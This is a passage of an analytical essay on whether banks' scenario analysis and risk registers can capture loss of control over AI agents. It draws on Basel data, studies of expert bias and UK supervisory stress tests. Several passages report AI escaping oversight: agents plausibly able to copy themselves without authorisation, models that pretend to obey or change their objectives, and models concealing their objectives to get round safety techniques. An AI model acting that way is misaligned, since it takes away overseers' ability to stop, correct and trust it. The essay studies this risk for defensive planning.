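# Can enterprise scenario analysis represent loss of control over AI systems?

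## What scenario analysis, risk registers and loss of control are

Scenario analysis is a structured process in which experts describe a severe event and estimate how often it would happen and what it would cost. Large firms use it for losses they have rarely or never suffered. Banks use it mainly to manage operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. Examples include a rogue trader, a flooded data centre and a payment file that is sent twice. The estimates feed the risk register, a firm's list of its risks. Each entry has an owner, a likelihood, an impact, controls and planned actions.

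Firms have begun to hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending payments or changing code without approval for each step. This could lead to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside what the people responsible intend and those people cannot promptly stop or correct them. A bank's own loss records offer little help in assessing such an event. Scenario analysis is meant to fill such gaps in the records, but it is much less clear that it can do so for loss of control.

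### Why firms imagine losses instead of counting them

Most operational losses are small, but a few large ones account for much of the money lost. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree international rules for banks, collected loss records from 119 banks. Its *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) covers about 10 million losses from periods when each bank's record-keeping was stable. The 41 losses of €100 million or more totalled €21.8 billion, a third of all the money lost. The median bank had no recorded loss of €10 million or more.

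A single bank therefore learns very little about its worst losses from its own past. Operational risk specialists use the term "return period" for the average time between events of a given size. A 1-in-100-year loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, so a bank with five years of records has about a 5% chance of finding a loss of that size in them (1 − 0.99⁵). For a 1-in-1,000-year loss, the chance is about 0.5%.

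The records also reflect the technology of their time. In the 2008 data, business disruption and system failures made up 2% of the number of losses of €20,000 or more, and 1.2% of their total value. A bank that ranked its risks by those figures would have put this category near the bottom.

Supervisors therefore made scenarios compulsory for banks that wanted to calculate their own capital requirement, the amount of shareholders' money a bank must have to absorb losses. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) required these banks to use four inputs: their own losses, losses at other firms, scenario analysis, and indicators of the business environment and internal controls. Scenarios were to supply "reasoned assessments of plausible severe losses". The resulting capital had to meet a 99.9% standard, meaning it had to cover losses in all but 1 year in 1,000.

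The Basel Committee found that at many banks, scenarios above €10 million outnumbered actual losses of that size by about 20 to 1. The typical bank's largest scenario was only about €65 million. But one Japanese bank submitted a scenario of €101.2 billion, so the format itself doesn't prevent people in a workshop from writing down an enormous number.

### From the workshop to the register

A hypothetical bank has equity of €20 billion and runs 2,000 AI agents that can move money and change code, all built on one supplier's model. Its operational risk team wants a scenario in which some of the payment agents make incorrect payments. The team has to choose the scenario, describe it, estimate its size and frequency, have others challenge the estimate, combine it with the bank's other scenarios, and record the result.

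The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) describes how 42 banks did this, based on survey answers from 2008. The Committee included only banks that had approval to use their own capital models or a serious prospect of getting it, so the figures describe the industry's more careful banks.

Of the 42 banks, 90% drew on their own past losses to choose scenarios, and 90% drew on other firms' losses. Most (79%) wrote scenarios for the whole group, and the same share wrote them for single business lines. Between scheduled reviews, 79% of the banks would update their scenarios after a reorganisation or merger, 74% after a major loss, 57% after a major change in computer systems and 48% after outsourcing. The invented bank's agents are both a new computer system and an outsourced one. By these figures, roughly half the banks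 could have brought in something similar without updating their scenarios until the next scheduled review.

To describe the event, 90% of the banks held workshops with people from several units, 69% held individual interviews, 19% used questionnaires, and one bank (2%) used voting. A workshop produces a story detailed enough for the bank to estimate the loss. At the invented bank, the story might begin on a Friday evening, when a supplier's update changes how the agents read invoices. Fifty agents start paying the wrong accounts, each releasing €20,000 a minute, for a total of €1 million a minute. Someone notices after two and a half hours, when the bank has lost €150 million before any recoveries.

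The experts then have to say how likely that is, and the form of the question matters. Of the 65 banks that gave the Basel Committee their scenarios, 34 attached one loss to one frequency, which here might be €150 million once in 50 years. Another 13 asked for a frequency for each range of losses, such as €10 million to €100 million. The remaining 18 asked for percentiles. Their experts might say that if the event happens, half of the cases will cost less than €10 million and 99% less than €200 million.

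When experts give percentiles, the curve fitted to their answers can produce loss figures that they never gave. The Committee fitted a lognormal distribution, a curve in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell shape, to the banks' answers to make them comparable. With a median of €10 million and a 99th percentile of €200 million, the spread parameter σ is ln(20)/2.326, or 1.29, and the 99.9th percentile is about €535 million, a figure none of the experts proposed. If they had said €150 million instead of €200 million, a quarter less, the 99.9th percentile would have been about €365 million, almost a third less.

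So small distortions in what experts say can become large ones in the result. The survey also asked which biases the banks addressed explicitly.

| Bias | What happens | Banks that addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | People read too much into a small number of past events and underestimate the risk | 40% |
| Motivational bias | People shade an estimate because its consequences matter to them | 33% |
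| Availability bias | People judge an event's likelihood by how easily examples come to mind | 31% |
| Anchoring | A number already seen pulls a later estimate towards it | 26% |
| Partition dependence | The way the form divides up the possibilities shapes the probabilities | 26% |

These numbers are low for banks that had volunteered for the strictest regime, and they may overstate how well the banks controlled bias, since a "yes" meant only that a bank did something about the bias, not that it worked. Practice also varied a good deal by region. Six of the ten North American banks addressed anchoring, compared with two of the twenty European banks. The Basel Committee concluded that banks lacked consistent controls for bias. It also warned that anchoring tends to make estimates of extreme losses too low. There is a large experimental literature on this point.

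The survey did not separately list group pressure, the influence of colleagues' opinions or seniority on what a person says or believes. This omission is odd because nine in ten banks got their estimates from meetings.

The note on partition dependence is also odd. People tend to start from equal probabilities, so their estimate for each of *n* listed events stays near 1/*n*. The Committee inferred that people underestimate rare events, but this tendency should make them overestimate a rare event that has its own line on the form. They underestimate the events nobody thought to list, which are grouped together under "other".

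Banks then review and challenge the scenarios. The Basel Committee's *Operational Risk* (2010), a draft of guidance for supervisors, describes the usual arrangement as three lines of defence: the managers of the business, an independent operational risk function, and independent reviewers such as auditors. In the survey, a risk control function reviewed the scenarios at 93% of banks and auditors did so at 83%. However, the Basel Committee noticed that the risk function often also ran the scenario process, in which case it was partly reviewing its own work. At 76% of banks someone compared the scenarios with experience or expertise, and at 62% with other data, which is possible only where such data exist.

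Banks that put scenarios into a capital model then combined them by simulation. For each simulated year, the computer draws a number of events, *N*, usually from a Poisson distribution (93% of the banks used it), which suits events that occur independently at a steady average rate. It then draws a cost for each event and adds the costs to get the year's total, *S* = *X*₁ + … + *X*ₙ. The capital requirement is the amount that *S* does not exceed in 99.9% of a very large number of simulated years. An event rarer than once in 1,000 years can leave that amount unchanged, however large its cost.

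At the 31 banks that used scenarios as a direct input to these models, scenarios accounted for a median 55% of the capital charge. The median was 37% for other firms' losses and 31% for the bank's own losses, each calculated over the banks that used that source. The regional medians for scenarios ranged from 33% in North America to 84% in Japan. Supervisors found that some banks had capped the size of the losses or scenarios that went into the model. The Committee allowed this if the bank assessed and documented why the cap was acceptable.

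The register entry is much shorter than the workshop discussion. The invented bank's entry might name the head of payments as owner, give a likelihood of once in 50 years and an impact of €150 million, list a spending limit and a manual stop as controls, and plan a quarterly test of the stop. The expected cost is €3 million a year. A loss of €20 billion, the bank's entire equity, would have the same expected cost if it came once in about 6,700 years. If the register ranked entries by expected cost, the two losses would rank equally.

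### What happened to the capital models

The Basel Committee has since withdrawn the approach that made the most use of scenarios. Its final Basel III standard of December 2017 replaced banks' own operational risk models with a formula. This was due to take effect in January 2023, but countries have adopted it at different speeds. The formula starts with the business indicator, a measure of a bank's size that combines its interest, fee and trading income. The capital charge is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above. A multiplier based on ten years of losses can then raise or lower the result, but national authorities may fix it at 1, as the European Union has done.

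If the invented bank's business indicator is €10 billion, it must hold 0.12 × 1 + 0.15 × 9 = €1.47 billion against operational risk. The calculation doesn't include the bank's 2,000 agents, so switching them all off or doubling their number would not change the requirement unless the bank's income changed.

Scenarios are still used in other parts of supervision. Banks must assess whether the minimum capital is enough for the risks they run, and supervisors review that assessment and can ask for more. Stress tests also use scenarios, including reverse stress tests, which start from the firm's failure and work back to events that could cause it. So does resilience testing. British regulators, for example, require banks to identify their important services, set a limit on how much disruption is tolerable, and test whether they can stay within it in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Supervisors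 generally expect scenarios to meet that standard, which means being bad enough to test the firm but credible enough to plan for.

The change probably both helps and hurts the analysis of risks like loss of control. If a workshop estimates a €20 billion loss, that figure no longer feeds directly into the minimum capital requirement, so managers have less reason to understate it but also less reason to pay attention to it. Resilience tests are more useful for assessing AI agents than the capital models were, because they examine whether the bank could keep making payments without the agents.

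### What counts as loss of control

Loss of control begins when a system is doing something that the people responsible for it do not want and their means of stopping it fail or come too late. Both conditions must hold. An agent that pays the wrong supplier and then runs into a spending limit has made an error, but the bank is still in control. If an employee uses an agent to steal money, the agent is doing what someone responsible for it intends, so the case is ordinary fraud. The cause of a loss of control can be a flaw in the model, a bad update, an outsider who has hijacked the agents, or behaviour that the model learned in training without anyone noticing.

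For this to be usable, "promptly" needs a definite meaning. In the Friday evening story the bank loses €1 million a minute, so taking five minutes to stop the system leads to a very different event from taking five hours. For agents that change code, a day's delay might do no harm, or it might let a fault spread into every backup.

Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025 for model developers, treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks and describes it as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for graver situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no ready way to regain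 it. A risk manager using the report's definition can fairly say that loss of control is a matter for governments. That position is hard to defend under the code's definition, which already applies to a bank that cannot shut down a model it uses.

Much of the confusion goes away if the term covers three separate kinds of event.

A **contained incident** is a loss of control that one firm suffers and ends by its own means. The Friday evening scenario is an example. Though it is expensive and embarrassing, the bank eventually cuts the agents' access and starts to recover the money.

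A **common-model incident** affects many firms at once because they rely on the same AI model. Suppose the supplier's faulty update reaches forty banks on the same evening. The invented bank can still switch off its own agents, but the banks it trades with have the same problem, and the supplier's engineers are busy helping all forty. If the bank tries to hire temporary staff or move to another supplier, it has to compete with the thirty-nine others trying to do the same.

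An **irrecoverable loss of control** is one that no firm or government can reverse. The bank's own losses stop once it no longer exists, and most of the harm falls on other people. It is far from clear what a euro figure in a risk register would mean for such an event.

The invented bank's reliance on one model matters even without the other thirty-nine banks. Suppose that each of its 2,000 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going badly wrong in a given year. If the failures are independent, the bank should expect about two a year, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000. If the failures all come from one flaw in the shared model, the average is the same, but all 2,000 agents fail together in one year out of 1,000 and none fail in the other years. An expert who thinks about one agent at a time will treat the failures as independent.

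Bank models made some allowance for losses that occur together. In the 2008 data, this allowance raised the typical bank's capital 8.3% above the level that fully independent losses would imply. Under the Basel rules, banks were also to use scenarios to examine several simultaneous losses, and to compare their scenarios with actual losses over time. That comparison is hard to make for a common-model incident, and impossible for an irrecoverable loss of control because no bank would survive to make it.

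### Four tests of whether a scenario represents the risk

An entry called "AI risk" in a register is little evidence that the process represents loss of control. To represent it usefully, the process has to pass four tests. It may well pass them for a contained incident but fail them for the other two kinds.

1. **The event gets on the list.** Someone has to propose it, and it has to survive the selection. The Basel rules sort operational losses into seven types, and none of them is an obvious home for a misbehaving agent. It could count as system misoperation, as a software failure or as an outsourcing problem. Internal fraud covers unauthorised transactions, but only where the act is of a type intended to defraud or to get round the rules. When an event could belong to three teams, each can assume that another has it.

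2. **The severity runs to the end of the event.** A workshop can include the right event and then stop the story early, at the moment when the manual stop works or at the largest loss that the managers find believable. A ceiling in the model does the same thing more openly. The typical bank's scenarios in 2008 implied a 1-in-1,000-year loss of €194 million, which is about 1% of the invented bank's equity.

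3. **The bank can defend the frequency.** This does not require precision. It requires reasons that an outsider could inspect and dispute, and a range that is honest about how little anyone knows. "Once in 50 years" with nothing behind it fails the test, and so does a blank where the number should be, if everyone then reads the blank as zero.

4. **The result can change a decision.** There has to be some estimate that would lead the bank to act differently: to lower the agents' payment limits, pay for a second supplier, keep enough staff who can still make payments by hand, or leave some of the 2,000 agents switched off. If the bank would do the same thing whatever the workshop said, it has no need of the workshop.

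## Choosing which scenarios to assess

The invented bank's operational risk team could think of hundreds of ways to lose a large sum but has time to run workshops on perhaps fifteen. Most of the choosing happens before any expert makes an estimate. The team goes through a standard list of risk types, looks at past losses, asks managers what worries them, and drops whatever seems too small. Loss of control can drop out at any of these stages without anyone deciding to exclude it.

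### How the long list gets shorter

The standard list shapes what people propose, because the team asks each business unit for its worst case under each type of risk. No Basel type fits a misbehaving agent well, so people may split the Friday evening event into separate, smaller scenarios. The payments team might propose that agents pay the wrong accounts until someone stops them after 40 minutes, at a cost of €40 million. The technology team might propose a faulty update that it reverses overnight, at a cost of €15 million, and procurement might propose a supplier outage that costs €30 million. Each team assumes that the other teams' safeguards work, but the €150 million event happens when those safeguards fail.

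Now suppose the bank assesses only events that could cost at least €100 million, or 0.5% of its equity. All three fragments fall below this materiality threshold, so nobody considers them together.

Another problem with the threshold is that it requires a rough size for the event before the workshop that is supposed to estimate it. For a flood, someone can look up the value of the building, but a common-model incident has no equivalent figure, so whoever fills in the form has to guess, and a low guess excludes the scenario. A frequency cut-off is worse. If the bank ignores anything rarer than once in 1,000 years, a manager who writes "once in 5,000 years" next to irrecoverable loss of control excludes it before anyone has checked the basis for that estimate.

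Records of past losses also leave out near misses. If an agent tries to pay the wrong supplier and a spending limit blocks the payment, the bank loses nothing and may record nothing. Yet near misses like this are some of the best evidence about loss of control the bank is likely to get. The bank can learn from losses at other firms only after one of them has had the accident and disclosed it.

Emerging-risk surveys are supposed to make up for this by asking managers or outside experts which risks they think are growing. The Bank of England runs a similar survey on risks to the whole UK financial system. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that in the first survey round of 2026, 82% of respondents put cyberattack among their top five risks and 26% named cyber risk as the biggest. Asking for the top five is a good way to find the risks people agree on, but a risk that every respondent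 ranked sixth would score zero.

### Availability bias

People's answers on a survey form depend on what comes to mind, and the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that this can mislead them. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But it's much easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K as the third letter, and 105 of the 152 people thought that most of the five were more common as the first.

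That experiment is less decisive than its fame suggests, because most consonants are more common at the start of words. People who answered "first" may have been following a rule that usually works. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem. They played people recorded lists of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

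How easily people recall examples seems to affect their judgments separately from how many they recall. In 1991 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked some people to recall six occasions when they had been assertive, and others to recall twelve. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, even though they had come up with more examples, apparently because the last few were so hard to recall.

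The bias can affect scenario selection in either direction. People may underrate events that nobody has experienced because they are hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues described an invented disease to students. Some read about easily imagined symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Among students who tried to imagine catching the disease, those given the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given the obscure symptoms thought they were less likely to.

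Scenario analysis usually addresses a neglected risk by asking people to imagine it, but this can backfire when the risk is hard to picture. If a facilitator asks payment managers to imagine agents that "pursue goals of their own", the managers may fail to picture anything and come away thinking the event is less likely than they did before. A specific, mundane story about an update, some invoices and an empty office will probably work better.

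People also tend not to notice what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram gave 39% of the probability to three branches (the starting system, the ignition and vandalism) and 8% to "all other problems". A different group saw the diagram without those three branches. Their figure for "all other problems" should have been about 47%, but it was 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. A risk manager reading a list of scenarios could similarly overlook the ones it omits.

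People also overestimate the likelihood of events they hear about often. In the 1970s, Lichtenstein, Slovic and others asked Americans how many people died from various causes. Their answers implied that accidents killed about as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. Accidents get into the news more often than deaths from disease do.

News coverage can lead a bank to overrate AI catastrophe in general and underrate the contained incident it could prepare for. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that, in one week in September 2026, a researcher left the AI developer Anthropic with a warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. A bank that held its selection meeting that week might well have ranked AI higher than it would have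 in a quieter one. But its managers would have been picturing extinction, which a bank can do little about. If they set that aside as none of their business, they might have set aside the contained incident too.

These experiments are a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size, since most participants were students or members of the public judging words, names and diseases. The bank can reduce the error by starting from its systems instead of from stories. It lists everything that can move money or change code, and asks what each item could do in the time it would take to stop it. The list includes the 2,000 agents regardless of news coverage, and the bank can assess what they could do without first imagining why they would go wrong.

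### What supervisors have chosen to test

Like banks, supervisors have to choose which scenarios to assess, and their choices matter more because banks copy them. So far, supervisors have concentrated on four kinds of AI event, none of which is quite loss of control.

| Event | How the harm arises | How it relates to loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Criminals or hostile states use AI to find and exploit flaws in software | The AI does what the attacker wants. It becomes loss of control if the attacker hijacks the bank's own agents and the bank can't stop them |
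| Herding | Trading agents at many firms react to the same news in the same way | Each agent may be doing its job. Nobody intends the combined result |
| Falling valuations | Investors decide that AI companies are worth less | None |
| Supplier failure | An AI or cloud service stops working | Close to the reverse: the agents stop when the bank wants them to run |

The fullest account comes from the UK, where a committee of MPs had called for stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April with *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, which described work on all four events. The Bank was analysing how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets. It and its foreign counterparts were simulating the conditions in which trading agents herd. It was also adding AI scenarios to its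 cyber and operational tests. For supplier failure, Breeden pointed to a regime that puts suppliers under the regulators' oversight once the Treasury designates them as critical, though the Treasury had not yet designated any.

By July the emphasis had moved to cyberattack, the subject of all three scenarios for frontier AI (the most capable models) in the Bank of England's stability report. In the best scenario, defenders stay ahead, though constant patching strains firms and causes some outages. In the middle scenario, large firms cope, but trouble at a shared supplier disrupts several institutions at once. In the worst, attackers get hold of powerful models quickly and the backlog of unfixed flaws grows sharply, so similar flaws can bring down several firms together. The Bank called the other ways frontier AI could affect financial stability "less immediate, and in some cases more speculative",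 although its staff were also studying AI agents that make payments or trade.

The same chapter cites evidence directly relevant to loss of control. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had concluded in May that the leading developers' internal agents plausibly had the means to deploy themselves without authorisation, for example by copying themselves, but could not do so robustly. The Bank of England used this to show that models still have difficulty operating covertly and reliably, so fully autonomous cyberattacks on well-defended targets were probably still out of reach. That is a fair use of the finding, but an agent installing itself somewhere without approval is also an early stage of loss of control, and none of the three scenarios includes this.

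Most of what is publicly known about the 2027 resilience test also concerns cyber risk. The Bank of England will include a frontier AI scenario and examine how individual firms and the sector respond to incidents and restore services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The separate 2026 test concerns the failure of a cloud provider and other third parties, and will produce findings in summer 2027. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, all systemic firms are invited in rotation and participation is voluntary. The authorities also planned a December 2026 rehearsal of their own response to simultaneous frontier AI incidents.

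The other exercise that could include an AI scenario is the system-wide exploratory scenario, which follows one shock through banks, insurers and investment funds to see how their reactions affect one another. The current one is about private markets and includes a fall in AI valuations. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), by Bloomberg's reporters in Claims Journal, quotes people familiar with the discussions as saying that turmoil caused by AI is among the options for the next one. As of October 2026, there was no decision, and other topics were possible. The officials' worries about AI in that article were herding, weak cyber defences and a valuation bubble.

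There is a reasonable case for assessing cyber scenarios first. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, asked firms about their use of AI agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still played a limited part in the functions that matter most to the financial system. However, the article also reports that 88% of firms in the authorities' research expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

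However, loss of control doesn't require broad autonomy. The invented bank's payment agents would count among the 46%, since each works within restrictions, yet they still lose €1 million a minute on a Friday evening. The Financial Policy Committee warned in November that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, and Business Quarter noted that this could happen even if every system worked as intended. The case where agents don't work as intended and nobody can stop them in time has had much less attention.

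A bank that can make payments without its AI agents can do so whether they have crashed, been hacked or gone wrong by themselves. In that respect the cause hardly matters, but I think ignoring it altogether would be a costly mistake.

An outage leaves the bank's records unchanged, whereas agents that have spent hours paying the wrong accounts or changing code leave records that nobody can trust. An outage also doesn't require anyone to decide to switch the agents off. The Bank of England's 2022 test was closer to loss of control than an outage is, because it asked users of a retail payments scheme to model a disruption that damaged data integrity.

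Advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, were more willing to name loss of control as a risk. Their paper, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), listed eleven features of AI that could make the financial system more fragile, then added two "potential features". One was that AI might become self-aware and escape human control. It might stop responding to commands, only pretend to respond, or change the objectives people had given it. The other was that people might come to rely on AI so completely that they could no longer do the work themselves.

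Naming the event is an advance, but tying it to self-awareness makes it look more remote than it is. The invented bank's agents need no self-awareness to misread invoices after an update. The advisers' main list is arguably more useful to a risk manager. They ranked the difficulty of monitoring AI as the most important feature, including the possibility that users can't tell whether an agent is doing what they intended. They ranked the widespread use of similar models third. Cecchetti and colleagues pointed out that traditional stress tests capture this badly because they trace contagion through what banks owe one another. Forty banks that share a flawed model may fail on the same evening even if they owe one another nothing.

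### Whether AI needs a category of its own

In its 2026 framework for bank examiners, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, instructs examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category. It also does not require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI, meaning a statement of how much AI risk they will accept. Banks should manage AI's contribution to operational, credit, compliance and other risks within the framework they already have for each. The OCC now calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

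The OCC wants stricter controls on agents whose failure or misuse could have worse consequences, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Examiners are also to consider whether a bank can detect, contain and recover from an agent's failure while its critical work continues, which clearly covers a contained incident.

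The argument for this approach is that AI causes harm through risks that banks already manage. The head of payments has the staff, limits and authority to deal with a wrong payment, whether or not AI caused it. If the bank assigned the same event to a new head of AI risk, it might end up with two register entries and a dispute over who should act. A separate category could also encourage people to sort risks by technology, so that they closely examined a harmless chatbot but barely checked an old program that can empty an account.

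The argument against it is that nobody is responsible for the total risk. Suppose the invented bank spreads its 2,000 agents across payments, lending, software and customer service, and each of the four units is prepared to lose up to €200 million in a single event. Each estimates that a failure of its own agents would cost €150 million, which is within its limit. But a flaw in the shared model would hit all four units at once and cost €600 million. The recovery plans may also conflict. If each unit plans to borrow the same 300 experienced staff to do the work by hand, there won't be enough staff when all four need them at once.

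Banks could deal with this under the OCC's framework, which encourages examiners to trace how AI transmits risk from one category to another but explicitly doesn't require banks to add the risks up. A bank could keep its existing categories and still make one person responsible for everything that depends on the shared model, with a duty to propose at least one scenario in which all of it fails. Banks already do something like this for cyber risk, which usually counts as operational risk but has its own senior officer. Without a requirement, though, adding up the risks depends on someone inside the bank wanting to do it, and no single unit has a reason to propose a common-model incident.

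### Company filings as a substitute for risk registers

Firms rarely publish their risk registers, so it is hard to check how many list loss of control. The nearest public substitute is the risk factors section of the documents that companies file for investors. In 2025, the Conference Board, a business research group, and the data firm ESGAUGE found that 72% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 index disclosed at least one material AI risk in this section, up from 12% in 2023. The most common risk was damage to reputation, at 38%, followed by cybersecurity, at 20%.

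Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing by SpaceX, a rocket company and rival AI developer. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words and the one from Meta's share offering at 15,600. Length is a poor measure of danger, however, since the second-longest section in that comparison, at 50,400 words, came from the quantum computing company Quantinuum.

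Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also describes something close to loss of control inside the company. Its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted its warning that misaligned behaviour, or behaviour the company does not intend, could lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

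If a developer tells its investors that its models might escape its controls, the risk team at a bank that buys agents from that developer has a documented reason to put that event on its own list of scenarios. Anthropic also warned that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. The invented bank should therefore hesitate before listing insurance as a control against a common-model incident.

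Filings have serious limits as evidence, though. Lawyers write risk factors largely to protect a company from investors who might later say they weren't warned. Because including a risk is usually less costly than leaving it out, a long list may reflect caution about lawsuits more than concern about the risks. Risk factors also rarely include probabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan noted, but the warnings that she and Ortutay quoted use only "could" or "may". An investor can't tell from that wording whether the company thinks the chance is one in ten or one in a million.

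Even careful readers disagree about what such a document implies. Mills called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. By contrast, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and played down the danger "quite a lot".

A company that doesn't mention loss of control in its filings may still have assessed it. Companies have to disclose what would matter to an investor, and the invented bank's Friday evening event would cost 0.75% of its equity. The bank could have a detailed scenario for the event, a named owner and a quarterly test of the manual stop, and reasonably disclose none of this. A paragraph about autonomous AI in a filing is also weak evidence, because a bank's lawyers could have adapted it from a competitor's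 filing while the bank had nothing on the subject in its risk register.

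## Setting how severe and how plausible the scenario is

Once the Friday evening event is on the invented bank's list, the operational risk team has to decide how severe to make it. The scenario could involve 50 agents or 2,000, and they could pay the wrong accounts for ten minutes or a whole weekend. Supervisors want a scenario that is "severe but plausible", but they have not quantified either term.

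### What supervisors mean by the phrase

Capital stress tests examine whether a bank has enough money to absorb a shock. In the Basel Committee's *Stress testing* (2026), the adverse scenario consists of economic and financial conditions much worse than the baseline. A written narrative explains how the scenario captures the bank's risks, and a bank that leaves out a material risk should document why. The Committee accepts scenarios without historical precedent when new vulnerabilities have appeared or when the data contain no severe crisis. A lack of precedent is therefore a poor reason to leave out loss of control.

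Operational resilience rules are about whether the bank can keep providing a service. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, calls a firm's limit on disruption to an important service its impact tolerance, which always includes a length of time. The firm sets this limit by assuming that a disruption will happen, regardless of its cause or probability. If the invented bank decides customers can go without reliable payments for 24 hours, it has to show that it could restore them within that time in severe but plausible scenarios.

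Under the PRA's rules, a service that is running but unreliable is also outside the tolerance. This matters for AI agents because payments never stop on the Friday evening, so a bank that timed only outages would record no disruption. The PRA also accepts that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it when the firm can't confirm that its data is reliable.

A bank can leave a scenario out of a capital test if it judges the scenario implausible. Under the resilience rules, it may still have to test such a scenario. The PRA doesn't require firms to stay within tolerance in circumstances "beyond severe or implausible", but it does want them to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed that tolerance.

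British regulators deliberately left "severe but plausible" undefined, according to the Investment Association's *Operational Resilience* (2024), a guide from the trade body for UK investment managers. They wanted the standard to change as risks changed, and expected good practice to develop over time. The association's members disagreed about what the phrase meant, and the Financial Conduct Authority found that some firms' scenarios were too mild. A working group of 14 firms responded by writing a library of scenarios, each with a short and a long duration. A scenario that lasts less than the short duration may not be severe enough, and one that lasts more than the long duration "may start to stretch plausibility".

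| Event | Short duration | Long duration |
|---|---|---|
| One technology fails completely | 48 hours | 120 hours |
| Much of the critical data becomes corrupted | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| Ransomware hits the firm's technology | 72 hours | 2 weeks |
| A systemic technology supplier is unavailable | 12 hours | 24 hours |
| A supplier suffers a cyberattack | 24 hours | 2 weeks |

The group based these ranges on its members' own scenarios and on real incidents, which makes them easy to defend but a poor guide to events that no firm has yet experienced. A bank that assumed its AI supplier would restore service within 24 hours would be at the severe end of the library's range and could still be far too optimistic.

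### Three ways to fix the severity

One way to set the severity is to choose a return period and use the severity that corresponds to it. Suppose payment outages of more than 4 hours happen about once a year, and outages of more than 12 hours about once in ten years. If the duration keeps tripling each time the frequency falls tenfold, the 1-in-100-year outage lasts 36 hours. The invented bank has no such pattern for agents that go out of control. To choose a severity, it would have to guess the same frequency that it would then ask a workshop to estimate.

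Another way is to take a past event and make it worse. In August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The invented bank could stretch those 45 minutes to two and a half hours, or to a weekend. Managers can't dismiss such a precedent as science fiction. But however long the event lasts, the scenario still describes the same kind of failure. Knight's software repeated one mistake and did nothing to get round the people trying to stop it.

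The bank can also agree a narrative with its supervisor, which requires no data. British regulators expect to discuss with firms how and why they chose their scenarios. Under the rules set out in *Prudential Practice Guide CPG 230 Operational Risk Management* (2026), the Australian supervisor, APRA, can go further and require a bank to include a scenario that APRA has written. This is probably the most practical route for loss of control, since it takes the choice away from managers who would prefer a mild scenario. But it works only if the supervisor has thought about the event, and most supervisors' AI scenarios so far have been about cyberattacks.

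Whichever method the bank uses, it can test more than one level of severity. The Investment Association suggests starting with a baseline and adding "stress factors" until the firm can no longer stay within its tolerance. The invented bank might start with 50 agents misbehaving for two and a half hours, then suppose that the manual stop fails, then that the agents have also changed code in the backups. Finding which addition pushes recovery past 24 hours is more useful than debating which version counts as severe.

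### Measuring plausibility as a distance

For financial risks there is a formal method. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, measured how plausible a scenario is by its Mahalanobis distance from normal conditions:

Maha(*r*) = √[(*r* − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (*r* − μ)]

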